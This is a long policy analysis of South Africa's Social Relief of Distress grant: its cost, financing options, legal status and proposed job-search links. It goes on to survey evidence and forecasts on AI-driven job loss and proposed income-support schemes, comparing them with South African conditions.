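The government will spend just under R290 billion on grants in 2026/27. *Sassa to Spend R290-Billion On Social Grants This Year* (Damons, 2026) reports that this is 11.2% of government spending, the same share as in 2006/07, although the number of recipients has more than doubled. Over those 20 years, spending on grants grew by 86% after inflation and rose from 2.8% to 3.6% of GDP, so total government spending must also have grown faster than the economy. Because grants take the same share of the budget as in 2006/07, they don't explain any fall in the share going to schools and clinics.

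In February Treasury set aside R36.4 billion to pay the SRD grant until 31 March 2027, SAnews reported. At R370 a month, or R4,440 a year, that covers 8.2 million people. By October the grant had fewer recipients than expected, and Treasury had cut the allocation to R35.6 billion, enough for 8.0 million, according to GroundUp's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* (2026). The old-age grant costs about R121 billion, more than three times as much, and goes to half as many people.

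### Paying everyone who qualifies

About 16.5 million adults met the SRD grant's rules in 2022. Paying each of them R370 a month, or R4,440 a year, would cost R73 billion a year, which is R37 billion more than the February allocation. National Treasury expects R521.4 billion from VAT this year at the present rate of 15%, or about R35 billion per percentage point. Raising the extra R37 billion would therefore take roughly one more point of VAT, if people kept buying as much as before, or about 4.4% more revenue from personal income tax.

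Raising the payment to the food poverty line as well would cost far more. The total would be R169 billion at R855 a month, the line when Treasury drew up the budget, and R172 billion at the present line of R868.

These costs are calculated as if every eligible adult applied and got paid, which has not happened with any South African grant. Take-up of the Child Support Grant peaked at 87%. If 80% of eligible adults received the SRD grant, its cost would fall from R73 billion to R59 billion.

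Treasury's figures in court were higher, mostly because it assumed a bigger payment. The lowest of the three in GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* is R70.6 billion a year for paying 16.8 million people at the grant's "current value". That works out to R350 a month each, the rate before April 2024, so Treasury seems to have used the old payment. At R370 the cost is R74.6 billion, close to the R74 billion that Treasury gave in October 2026 as the yearly cost if the government loses its appeal.

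The next figure, R93.5 billion, would pay 18 million people about R433 a month, an amount raised for inflation. Treasury's highest figure, R139 billion, equals the cost of paying 17.5 million people R663 a month. In 2023 the Department of Social Development considered payments of up to R663, according to allAfrica, but other combinations of payment and income limit would cost the same. The High Court did not name an amount, so R139 billion is the cost of a generous response to the judgment, and the government could comply for much less.

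Campaigners asked in court for increases closer to inflation, which would cost even less. The SRD grant would be about R460 if it had kept up with prices, according to the Universal Basic Income Coalition's *Vulnerable people will lose their grants* (2026). Paying that amount to the current 8.2 million recipients would cost about R9 billion more a year.

#### How much the bank check saves

The way SASSA counts income affects the cost more than any of these increases would. In *Proposal for the extension, redesign, and repurposing of the SRD*, Orkin, Goldman and colleagues (2024) updated their earlier estimates and simulated the bank check. They found that 16.4 million adults would be eligible if SASSA looked only at each person's own income. The number fell to 7 million when they approximated the real check by applying the limit to both the person's income and the household's, and by excluding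 anyone whose income spiked for one month.

At R370 a month, paying the 9.4 million people who drop out would cost R42 billion a year, more than the whole SRD budget. The simulation also helps explain why approvals stay so close to the number the budget allows, since a check this strict would hold the total near 8 million even if no one at SASSA were counting approvals. The simulation uses 2014/15 survey data adjusted to 2021, so the 7 million figure is approximate.

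#### A higher limit or a higher payment

Orkin and colleagues also modelled a larger budget, and their results suggest giving priority to a higher payment over a higher income limit. Raising the limit from R760, the food poverty line they used, to R1,558, the upper-bound line at the time, would increase the cost from R32 billion to R58.6 billion and reduce food poverty by 7 percentage points instead of 6.2. Keeping the higher limit and raising the payment from R370 to R530 would cost another R25.5 billion and reduce food poverty by a further 3.4 points. For about the same extra money, the higher payment would lift roughly four times as many people above the food poverty line as the higher limit.

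Most people with incomes between R760 and R1,558 can already buy enough food, so raising the income limit would reduce hunger less than raising the payment would. The researchers still recommend the higher limit, partly because it would include people whom the bank check wrongly refuses. It would also nearly double the share of people below the upper-bound poverty line who get the grant, from 23% to 42%. A government concerned only with hunger would raise the payment first, but being fair to people with the same needs would require spending on both changes.

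A grant for every working-age adult would need no means test. Orkin and colleagues estimate that paying R510 a month to 34.6 million people would cost R211.7 billion a year, and that the state could recover R46.7 billion of this from better-off people through income tax. They describe the remaining gap as just under R100 billion, but subtracting the second figure from the first leaves R165 billion, or about R129 billion after deducting the cost of the SRD grant, which the new grant would replace.

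The table compares these versions. The last column is only a measure of size and assumes that the government funded the extra cost entirely through VAT and recovered nothing through other taxes.

| Version | People | Monthly payment | Yearly cost | Extra points of VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 allocation | 8.2 million | R370 | R36 billion | none |
| Everyone eligible | 16.5 million | R370 | R73 billion | 1.1 |
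| Treasury's inflation-adjusted version | 18 million | about R433 | R94 billion | 1.6 |
| Treasury's highest estimate | perhaps 17.5 million | perhaps R663 | R139 billion | 3.0 |
| Everyone eligible, at the food poverty line | 16.5 million | R868 | R172 billion | 3.9 |
| Every working-age adult | 34.6 million | R510 | R212 billion | 5.0 |

### Taxes, debt and growth

Economists disagree about how taxes or borrowing on this scale would affect South Africa's slow-growing economy. The most cited warning comes from *The macroeconomics of establishing a basic income grant in South Africa* (Hollander, Havemann and Steenkamp, 2022). The paper uses a general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which households, firms and the government react to each other, so a tax rise also changes hiring, prices and interest rates. The model came out of work for National Treasury, according to Codera's *The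 macroeconomics of establishing a basic income grant in SA*.

According to a summary from Stellenbosch University, a basic income grant slows growth in the model because the government pays more to borrow, taxes rise, and the grant crowds out private spending and other public spending. The grant also supports growth because poor households buy more, but the harm to growth outweighs this benefit in all the main results and increases with the size of the grant.

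The largest grant considered was R840 a month for 33 million people, at a cost of R333 billion in 2020 prices. In the model, debt is higher by 42% of GDP after five years, VAT is 18% and personal income tax has nearly doubled. The economy has 914,000 fewer jobs (6%) than it would have without the grant. A smaller version reduces employment by 198,000 jobs, or 1.3%.

The tax figures are hard to reconcile with the cost. The grant would cost about R440 billion in today's money, but nearly doubling personal income tax would raise around R800 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. Either the three measures are partly alternatives, or higher taxes shrink the model economy so much that they raise far less than they appear to.

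Nobody in government is proposing a R440 billion grant, which would be 12 times the size of the SRD budget. Hollander and colleagues are less pessimistic about extending the SRD grant than the people who quote them. They found that an extension could be affordable if taxes rose to pay for it. That leaves the government with a political problem about who should pay more tax, rather than a lack of money.

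#### What the warning depends on

How lenders react matters most for any plan that relies on borrowing. If investors charge more interest as debt rises, the government has to raise taxes or cut other spending to pay it. This was a serious danger in 2022, but the position has since improved. Godongwana (2026) said in *2026 Budget Speech* that debt would stabilise at 78.9% of GDP in 2025/26 and fall to 76.5% by 2028/29. By October, all three big rating agencies had taken positive action on South Africa during the year, according to *Medium-Term Budget Policy Statement 2026* (Godongwana, 2026).

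Borrowing costs would probably react less today than in 2022, but that improvement came from holding spending down. The government plans a primary surplus (revenue minus all spending except interest) of 1.6% of GDP this year, or about R131 billion. Borrowing to pay everyone eligible for the SRD grant would use up more than a quarter of it.

The other important assumption is what recipients do with the cash. In the Stellenbosch summary, the grant helps growth mainly through their spending. Critics of the model could add the grant's effects on job search, small businesses, and children's diets and learning. The gains from job search are small and short-lived in the South African studies, so including them would probably not change the answer much within five years. The effects on children might be larger but would take decades to show up.

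#### The case that the country can afford it

*Financing the basic income support in South Africa under fiscal constraints* reaches a much more favorable conclusion about a grant for unemployed people. The study compares several ways of raising the money, using a microsimulation, which applies the grant's rules to each household in a survey, and a different kind of general equilibrium model. It finds that the grant could reduce poverty and inequality in the short term, with "benign" effects on the economy and public finances, while the government looks for other ways to create growth and jobs.

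Much of the disagreement must come from the size of the grant, because far fewer than 33 million people are unemployed. The type of model probably matters too. Models like the one in this study usually trace goods, wages and taxes in detail but include little about the bond market, so extra debt does less damage in them. Neither approach is obviously better for South Africa, where the lack of jobs and the cost of debt both matter. But the two results are compatible, because a grant the size of the SRD grant, or twice that, could well be manageable even if one for every adult is not.

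IEJ's *'Jobs versus grants'* (2022) goes further and calls for a universal grant that the government would phase in up to the upper-bound poverty line and fund through progressive taxes rather than VAT. It argues in part that cash makes local economies grow. In Zambia, recipients' consumption rose by 25% more than the value of the transfer, and in Ghana recipients' spending raised local incomes by 2.5 times.

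Those multipliers are a poor guide to a national grant, because much of the boost in a village comes from money that arrives from outside it. South African taxpayers would fund a national grant, and they would have spent or invested some of that money themselves. The economy would gain only from the difference between what poor households do with the money and what taxpayers would have done. Recipients would also spend some of it on imports, or on groceries from chains with few local suppliers.

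Meeting the goal would also be expensive. Paying 34.6 million working-age adults the 2023 upper-bound poverty line of R1,558 a month would cost R647 billion a year, or 30% of the tax the government expects to collect this year. Stats SA has since redrawn the line, and at the current R2,962 the cost would be R1.2 trillion a year. The government would recover part of this by taxing people who did not need the grant, but no plausible multiplier effect from the spending would cover the rest.

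#### Who would pay

The IEJ objects to VAT because it takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. Orkin and colleagues agree that it is regressive, but think it is the easiest tax to raise quickly. Their other options are higher income tax rates, ending the tax credits for medical scheme members, and a wealth tax. They warn that nobody knows how much these would bring in, because people might change their behaviour to avoid them.

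The objection to VAT is weaker when the money goes to poor people. An extra percentage point would cost someone living on R994 a month (the R624 income limit plus the R370 grant) about R9 at most, and less if they spend much of their income on the basic foods that carry no VAT. An adult who qualified but had been getting nothing would gain R370. The losers among the poor would be households with no one on the SRD grant, such as a pensioner living alone, and the government could compensate them by raising other grants a little. After the fight over VAT in 2025, though, a finance minister is unlikely to try this soon.

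It has become harder to argue that there is no money. In October extra revenue allowed the government to spend R45.5 billion more this year than it had planned in February, according to SAnews' *Government identifies R38.1 billion in medium-term savings* (2026). That is more than the extra R37 billion a year needed to pay everyone eligible for the SRD grant. The government chose to spend it mainly on disaster relief, infrastructure, the tax authority and a reserve for the coming El Niño. Those choices are defensible, and one good year of revenue cannot pay for a permanent grant. IEJ (2026) also criticises the February budget for cutting planned non-interest spending by R5.2 billion this year and R14.2 billion next year even though the public finances had improved.

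### Savings from checking recipients

Treasury also hopes to spend less on people who already have grants. In October Godongwana announced R38.1 billion of savings over three years. The largest item, R13 billion, is to come from reducing fraud in social grants through biometric enrolment and tighter verification.

So far the checks have saved much less. By December 2025 SASSA had checked the bank accounts of about six million clients and the credit records of eight million, and flagged 291,581 people for review. It cancelled 34,661 grants and reduced another 8,599, so only about 15% of the people flagged lost any money. Treasury expected these changes to save R207 million in 2025/26.

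R13 billion over three years is about R4.4 billion a year, 21 times the R207 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because the R207 million covers only part of a year and cancelling a grant also saves money in later years. But to save R4.4 billion a year, SASSA would have to end about 630,000 Child Support Grants or about 150,000 old-age grants. Treasury expects the number of people on grants other than the SRD grant to fall from 17.8 million to 17.1 million by 2029/30. It expects this to save R6.2 billion, which it will spend on preventing violence against women and on child malnutrition.

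The Universal Basic Income Coalition doubts that the savings exist. SASSA has claimed higher savings from its reviews, R500 million from 70,000 grants, but even that is only a quarter of the R2 billion that Treasury expected from verification this year. SASSA also told Parliament that it had started with the most suspicious-looking cases, so later rounds should find less. Most of the cancellations came from missed reviews. SASSA would also have to do many more reviews while its operating budget falls by an average of 3.4% a year after inflation.

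The point about suspicious cases is a good argument against the income checks but a weaker one against biometrics, which are aimed at identity theft. If the coalition is right that officials commit the vast majority of grant fraud, that is also a reason for biometrics, since a fingerprint or photograph makes it harder for an official to invent a recipient. Biometrics do not help the mother who had no taxi fare on the day of her review.

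If Treasury saved R4.4 billion a year, it could raise the SRD grant by about R44 a month. The October budget instead spread the money across other government priorities, which undermines the argument that removing people who do not qualify will free up money for those who do.

### A grant that expires every year

The SRD grant was supposed to last six months but has run for six years, apart from the gap in 2021. In May 2025 the government extended it to March 2026 (Tshwete, 2025, *SA adjusts social grants budget to combat rising living costs*). National Treasury's *Consolidated spending plans* (2025) put the cost for the year to March 2026 at R35.2 billion. Six months later Godongwana extended the grant again, to March 2027 (Tembo, 2025, *Godongwana announces one-year extension of SRD grant*). The October 2026 extension runs to March 2028.

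The government's lawyers told the appeal court that Parliament votes each year on a new grant with the same name, so none of these decisions is an extension. The arrangement is useful to Treasury because the finance minister can decide each year how much to spend, and can end the grant by leaving it out of a budget, without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

That flexibility hurts recipients, because they can't plan around money that may stop in March. Treating the grant as temporary also makes it worse. The government argued in court that it made no sense to set up offices and hire staff for a "temporary provision", and it defends the monthly checks and the counting of every gift in the same way. If the government had known in 2020 that it would still be paying this grant in 2028, it would probably have built a better way to apply for it.

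### The Basic Income Support policy

In his State of the Nation Address in February 2026, President Ramaphosa said that the SRD grant would become permanent and turn into a "livelihoods" grant. Godongwana told reporters that month that the "finer details" would come in the October budget statement, but he did not mention the plan in October.

The detailed work has gone into the Department of Social Development's draft Basic Income Support policy, a plan for a permanent grant for working-age adults. The department took a draft to Cabinet in November 2024, and Cabinet sent it back with a request for stronger links between income support and employment. Treasury then gave the department three pages of questions. allAfrica's *Treasury to Decide On Basic Income Policy By July, MPs Told* (2026) describes the route that remained in June, as the department's deputy director-general, Brenda Sibeko,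 explained it to MPs:

1. Treasury says whether the revised draft answers its questions.
2. The Presidency assesses the policy's likely social and economic effects.
3. Cabinet approves the draft for public comment.
4. The department revises it and takes it back through government, and Cabinet gives final approval.
5. Parliament amends the Social Assistance Act.

Damons said that by 25 November the department had finished its work and considered the draft ready for Cabinet, but that Treasury insisted on waiting for the appeal court's ruling. Sibeko said the draft builds on the SRD grant's rules, so the department would have to revise it if the court struck them down. That is a fair reason to wait, but the High Court had already struck down most of those rules in January 2025, and the department could have prepared a version for each outcome.

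The department still hopes for final Cabinet approval by the end of March 2027, but four months is very little time for a court ruling, a public consultation and another round of approvals. Parliament would still have to change the law, and the extension to March 2028 leaves a year for that. Another extension seems likely.

The delay has a financial cause as well as a legal one. Sibeko told MPs that the government now funds the SRD grant through yearly allocations, while a permanent grant would need a permanent place in the budget. Treasury still worries about whether the country can afford that in the long run. Section 27 of the Constitution helps explain its caution, because a court may treat a shrinking benefit as a step backwards. A permanent grant would be much harder to cut in a bad year, so a finance ministry that expects bad years will want to start small, while recipients have an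 interest in starting with a larger grant.

### Job-search links and shared data

In the October budget statement, the government repeated its plan to combine the SRD grant with "labour market activation, skills development and enterprise support". It wants to do this through MzansiXchange, a new platform for sharing data between departments, which would connect recipients to jobs, training and business opportunities.

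Linking a grant to work could mean offering recipients help or refusing to pay those who do not look for a job. The government has not clearly said which it intends. The Universal Basic Income Coalition sees signs that Treasury is pushing for a requirement to look for work, and objects that unemployment is high because there are too few jobs, not because people are not trying hard enough.

The best argument for a requirement concerns eligibility more than effort. Anyone who had to appear at a labour office on a weekday morning would find it hard to hide a full-time job, so the rule might deter people who do not qualify better than the bank check does. It might also reach the third of jobless people who have given up looking for work, and it could win over voters and ministers who would never accept a permanent grant without a requirement.

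A job-search requirement would fall hardest on people who live far from jobs. In 2020, rural recipients spent R50 to R160 on a return trip to the post office. At those fares, one compulsory visit a month would use up 14% to 43% of the grant. SASSA or another agency would also have to check the job searches of 8 million people every month and hear appeals from those it cut off. With 8.6 million people already looking for work, the requirement would mostly add applicants for the same jobs.

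The coalition overstates the evidence when it says it "clearly shows" that conditions only exclude more people. IEJ's brief cites a trial in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, where villagers who got cash with no conditions worked more than people in comparison villages. But the trial had no group whose cash came with conditions, so it cannot show which approach works better. The closest South African precedent, the school attendance rule for the Child Support Grant, kept some children off the grant even though it carried no penalty.

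Offers of help are much less risky if recipients can ignore them. The shared platform makes this harder to guarantee, because the government also intends to use it to check recipients against other public records and find fraudulent claims. Someone who signs up for a training course with a small stipend would add to the data SASSA uses to decide whether she still qualifies. If recipients suspect that accepting an offer could cost them R370 a month, it will be sensible for many of them to decline.

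## Job loss from AI and the support proposed for it

South Africa had mass unemployment decades before software could do office work. People in richer countries now worry that AI will leave many of them able and willing to work but with no employer who needs them. By late 2026 this had not happened in the United States, which has the most detailed data. Unemployment there was low, and the clearest change was that firms were hiring fewer young people into jobs that AI can partly do. Forecasts for 2030 range from almost no effect to an unemployment rate of nearly 12%.

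### The jobs data

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Including them raises the rate to about 7%, compared with 44% on South Africa's similar LU3 measure.

Unemployment fell because the US labour force shrank, not because more people found work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force lost 1 million people over the year and the number of unemployed fell by 0.9 million, so the number in work hardly changed. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, thinks the country is running out of people to hire. The official figures partly support this. Only 328,000 Americans had stopped looking for work because they believed no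 jobs were available, compared with 3.7 million people in South Africa, whose labour force is about a seventh the size. But US hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, which is odd if employers are struggling to find workers.

Employers blame AI for a growing share of layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. It counted 692,510 from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026)). Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, up 160% from the same months of 2025 (CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026)). The share reached 28% in November, when consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, cited AI (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)).

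Employers give these reasons themselves, and one with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI caused the cuts. Other firms may cut jobs because of AI without saying so, or stop replacing people who leave. The monthly numbers also vary widely, with November's AI count more than 16 times October's. Even if the total of 142,393 is accurate, it is fewer than one in every 1,000 US jobs.

#### Young workers

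The evidence is stronger for people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a large language model could speed up, then tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

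The gap arose mainly because the firms hired fewer young people, and to a lesser extent because they lost more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it as an aid, employment is flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Exposed occupations were already on a somewhat different path around the time of the pandemic.

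Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. In official records of employment by industry, they found that young people's employment in exposed work had dropped by about 16% relative to other workers and other jobs. The same calculation gave drops of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, so a gap of this size can appear without AI. In the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, the drop was about 12%, but it shrank to 2%, which could easily be zero, when they averaged the data differently.

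Older workers in exposed jobs also lost ground in the two earlier episodes, but their employment held up in the recent one, so AI could still be part of the explanation. Against that, Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes one study in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations, and another in which job adverts for exposed work began to fall in 2022, when few firms can have been using AI. Meng and Chen also cite Danish research that found no decline in early-career jobs that was specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

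AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some US office jobs, but nobody can yet say how much of the drop is due to AI and how much to a generally weak market for new graduates. For income support, the way jobs are lost matters as much as the number lost, because a 23-year-old who has never been hired has no former wage for the state to replace and no record of insurance contributions. Most young South Africans without work are already in that position.

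### Forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario and 14% to a "rapid" one, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even so, their forecasts for the economy stayed fairly close to past trends. They reasoned that firms adopt new technology slowly, that chips and power plants take years to build, and that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. AI has improved quickly since the survey closed, and the same economists might well give the rapid scenario a higher chance today.

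Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model that turns assumptions about AI into figures for US jobs in 2030. It works roughly as follows:

1. AI takes over a share of the tasks in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work.
2. Firms need fewer people in those occupations, so some workers lose their jobs and wages there grow more slowly or fall.
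3. The same firms produce more, which raises demand for work that AI cannot do, such as nursing or electrical work.
4. Displaced workers look for jobs in those other occupations, and unemployment rises for as long as the move takes.

In the middle scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 2.5% of all workers have to change occupation by 2030, and 1.8% have done so by then. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% larger than it would be without AI, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers therefore collectively earn about the same as they would without AI, since 45% of 132 is about 60% of 100.

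Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has an interest in how governments respond to AI. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and some reviewers thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment. But their model also leaves out things that could make matters worse, including capable robots and the drop in spending when many people lose their wages at once.

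*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines the US budget over 30 years. In the harshest of its four scenarios, 6% of workers permanently drop out of employment and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth.

| Forecast or scenario | When | Effect on US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | Unemployment 0.1 points higher |
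| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | Unemployment 4.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | Unemployment nearly 12% |
| Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, if AI progress is rapid | 2030 and 2050 | Labour force participation falls from 62.6% to 59.1%, then 55%; AI accounts for about half the fall, or 10 million jobs |
| Dynan and colleagues, jobs lost and new ones emerge | About 30 years | 2% fewer workers; unemployment 1 point higher |
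| Dynan and colleagues, major permanent displacement | About 30 years | 6% fewer workers; unemployment 2 points higher |

The unemployment rates for the substantial and extreme scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Unemployment in every scenario is well below South Africa's 33.7%. The economists are very uncertain about 2050, though. If progress is rapid, their 80% range for labor force participation runs from 45.5% to 61%.

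People who build AI are also uncertain whether it will cause lasting job loss. Fortune (2026) traces how the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shifted during the year. In January he warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. By May he was stressing that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10%. In June he said the technology might inherently cause lasting job loss.

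### South Africa's exposure

The economists in the same survey also ranked 43 broad occupations by how they expected employment to change by 2030. General clerks and customer service clerks ranked near the bottom, and most economists expected the number of those jobs to fall, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The forecasts are for the United States, but the work is much the same in Cape Town or Durban, where call centres serve companies in Britain, the United States and Australia.

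If a British insurer replaces its Durban call centre with an AI system, the insurer and its customers keep the savings, the AI company earns the fees, and South Africa loses the wages. Call centres are among the few formal employers that hire school-leavers without experience, so the job losses would fall on an age group whose unemployment rate is already 47.3%.

If South Africa lost 100,000 call-centre and clerical jobs, the official unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.4 points. But the loss would cancel all the job growth of the third quarter of 2026 and add 100,000 people to the 8.6 million already looking for work. Those with enough contributions could draw on the Unemployment Insurance Fund for a while. After that, they could receive the SRD grant if their bank deposits stayed under R624 a month.

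More than a quarter of employed South Africans work outside the formal sector, many of them in trading, building or domestic work that a language model cannot do. Their jobs are less directly exposed to AI, but they depend on customers who earn wages. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay in jobs that AI cannot do rises 34% above what it would be without AI, because employers compete for scarce workers. That seems unlikely in South Africa, where a third of the labour force is already available for hire.

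### Proposals for people who lose out

The two best-known plans come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic (2026) published a framework for the United States in June, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a longer list of ideas in April. Both firms want governments to let the technology spread, which gives them a reason to promise support for people who lose out. Most of the ideas are older than either company.

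Anthropic ties each measure to the unemployment rate. It proposes preparing at about 5%, expanding temporary support at about 10%, and considering permanent redistribution above historical peaks. South Africa's unemployment rate is well above the last threshold, but without the record output that Anthropic expects to accompany such high unemployment. The rate can also be misleading because it can fall when people leave the labour force, as it did in the United States this year. Anthropic accepts this and wants governments to watch labour force participation, wages and underemployment as well.

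#### Longer unemployment insurance

US law already lets people claim unemployment insurance for longer when a state's unemployment is high, but these extensions can start late, and Congress has often had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform. It cites research showing that longer benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped them keep up essential spending. Brookings lists current US proposals, which include more generous payments because office workers have higher wages to replace.

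Administration is weak in the US, as it is in South Africa. Many states run their systems on old computers that were overwhelmed during the pandemic. These states took months to pay emergency extensions and sent out billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic also proposes that payments should converge on a common floor for people who stay out of work for years, since it becomes hard to justify paying someone more than a neighbour because of a job that disappeared long ago.

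Anthropic proposes a monthly "basic needs relief" payment for people who have used up their insurance and for new entrants who cannot find a first job. New entrants would have to document their job search, and people who took work in fields short of staff, such as care or teaching, would get more. The payment resembles an SRD grant with a job-search requirement, and it would also need a way to check millions of people's circumstances.

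#### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job, usually for a year or two and up to a cap. If someone loses a job paying $5,000 a month and takes one paying $3,500, a scheme that covers half the difference would add $750 a month. This gives workers a reason to accept a job sooner, which saves the state money on unemployment benefits.

Amodei has called for wage insurance, and Anthropic proposes introducing it before unemployment rises. A US study suggests that the scheme paid for itself through lower benefits and higher tax receipts, but evaluations in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance suits the middle scenario, in which a laid-off programmer can eventually find other work, but it does not help someone who gets no job offers.

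#### Universal basic income

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work, so it reaches young people who have never been hired. Anthropic mentions it as a possibility for the most severe case without endorsing it.

Economists were divided in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, with 37.4% supporting it and 38.2% opposing it. They expected it to reduce labour force participation by 2 percentage points. Among the public, 47.9% were in favour. Economists much preferred retraining, which 71.8% supported and which they expected to raise participation by 1 point if AI progress was rapid. That preference makes sense if there are jobs for people who retrain. If there are not, better-prepared applicants may end up competing for the same jobs, as the fading gains from the SRD grant suggest.

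#### A public wealth fund

OpenAI's plan includes a fund that would invest on the public's behalf and pass the returns to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues for this approach on the grounds that if machines produce more of the wealth, most of it will go to whoever owns them, so everyone should own a part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies each hand over 5% of their shares.

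The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the 5% offer is either based on hype or far too little to cover the damage, and that it creates perverse incentives either way. A government that gets part of its income from AI dividends would have a reason to go easy on AI companies.

The objection that the fund would be too small is strong. If the companies were worth $10 trillion in total and the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, a 5% stake would yield $20 billion, or about $60 a year for each American, which is less than a quarter of what the SRD grant pays. At that payout rate, giving every American $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $100 trillion, more than three times US GDP. A fund could become important if it started early, held much more than 5% and kept its returns for decades, but it would not help someone laid off in 2028. Anthropic acknowledges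 the same limit in its own version, an investment account for every American.

#### Guaranteed jobs

Economists and the public disagree most about a job guarantee, under which the state employs anyone who cannot find other work. Of the economists surveyed, 13.7% supported it and 56.8% opposed it, while 57.1% of the public supported it.

Anthropic does not go as far as proposing a job guarantee, but it would spend part of any AI surplus on jobs caring for or teaching people, where the United States already has shortages. South Africa's school assistants did this kind of work. Children can learn more with a well-trained assistant, but each year of work costs as much as 11 or 12 SRD grants. The gap between a basic payment and a wage would be smaller in a rich country, so the jobs would look less expensive by comparison, but they would be no easier to run well.

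#### Taxes on AI and capital

All these measures need money, and most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, and workers receive 60 of every 100 units of GDP. The government collects 18 from wages and 6 from capital, or 24 in all. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 132 and the labour share is 45%, so the government collects 17.8 from wages and 10.9 from capital, or 28.7 in all. Revenue falls from 24% of GDP to 22%, but the government has about a fifth more money.

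The country would therefore have more to spend on displaced workers even without a new tax, if the growth arrived and the owners of the capital paid tax there. A country that rents its AI from foreign companies, as South Africa would, could be left with the 17.8 and the original 6 just as more of its people needed help.

OpenAI's proposals include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Anthropic adds consumption taxes and levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens, the units of text that models process. In an earlier list, Anthropic suggested taxing automation itself once AI had measurably reduced wages and jobs, to compensate displaced workers. A country could collect a levy on use from foreign suppliers, but the levy would also make AI more expensive for a clinic that uses it to see more patients. Of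 the economists, 45.9% opposed a tax on computing power. Taxing profits avoids raising the price of AI use but is harder for a country where AI companies do not record their profits.

### How the conditions differ

South African grants go mostly to people with no recent wage, in a country with little tax revenue per person. A government that paid people for jobs lost to AI would usually have more revenue per person, but it would also have more lost income to replace.

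| Condition | Adults who qualify for the SRD grant | Workers displaced by AI in a rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Former earnings | Often none for years, or none ever | A recent wage, often a good one; none for young people whom firms never hired |
| Insurance records | Under 1% of jobless adults could claim in 2022 | Most laid-off employees have them; new entrants and many self-employed people do not |
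| Vacancies | Far too few: about three-quarters of job-seekers have searched for over a year | Adequate in the United States now, where 28% have searched for 27 weeks or more; uncertain if AI displaces many people at once |
| Tax base | GDP of about R8 trillion, or roughly $7,000 a person | US GDP of over $30 trillion, or roughly $90,000 a person, but federal debt of 101% of GDP |
| Income data | Bank deposits and old records; many people earn cash | Employers report most wages to the tax authority; records are weaker for casual and self-employed work |
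| Size of payment needed | At least enough for food; R370 is 43% of that | Perhaps half the old wage at first, to cover rent and debts |

The two cases differ most in the size of the payment. For a worker who had earned South Africa's median wage, the SRD grant's replacement rate, meaning the benefit as a share of the former wage, would be about 6%. Few employees anywhere would regard that as a replacement for their pay.

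#### Half a wage for a tenth of workers

Suppose AI displaces 10% of a country's workers, the state replaces half their pay, and pay makes up 60% of GDP, about the US share. If those workers earned the average, the annual cost is:

10% × 50% × 60% of GDP = 3% of GDP

South Africa spends 3.6% of GDP on all its grants and gives some money to 40% of its population. The other country spends a similar share of its GDP to give half a wage to a tenth of its workers.

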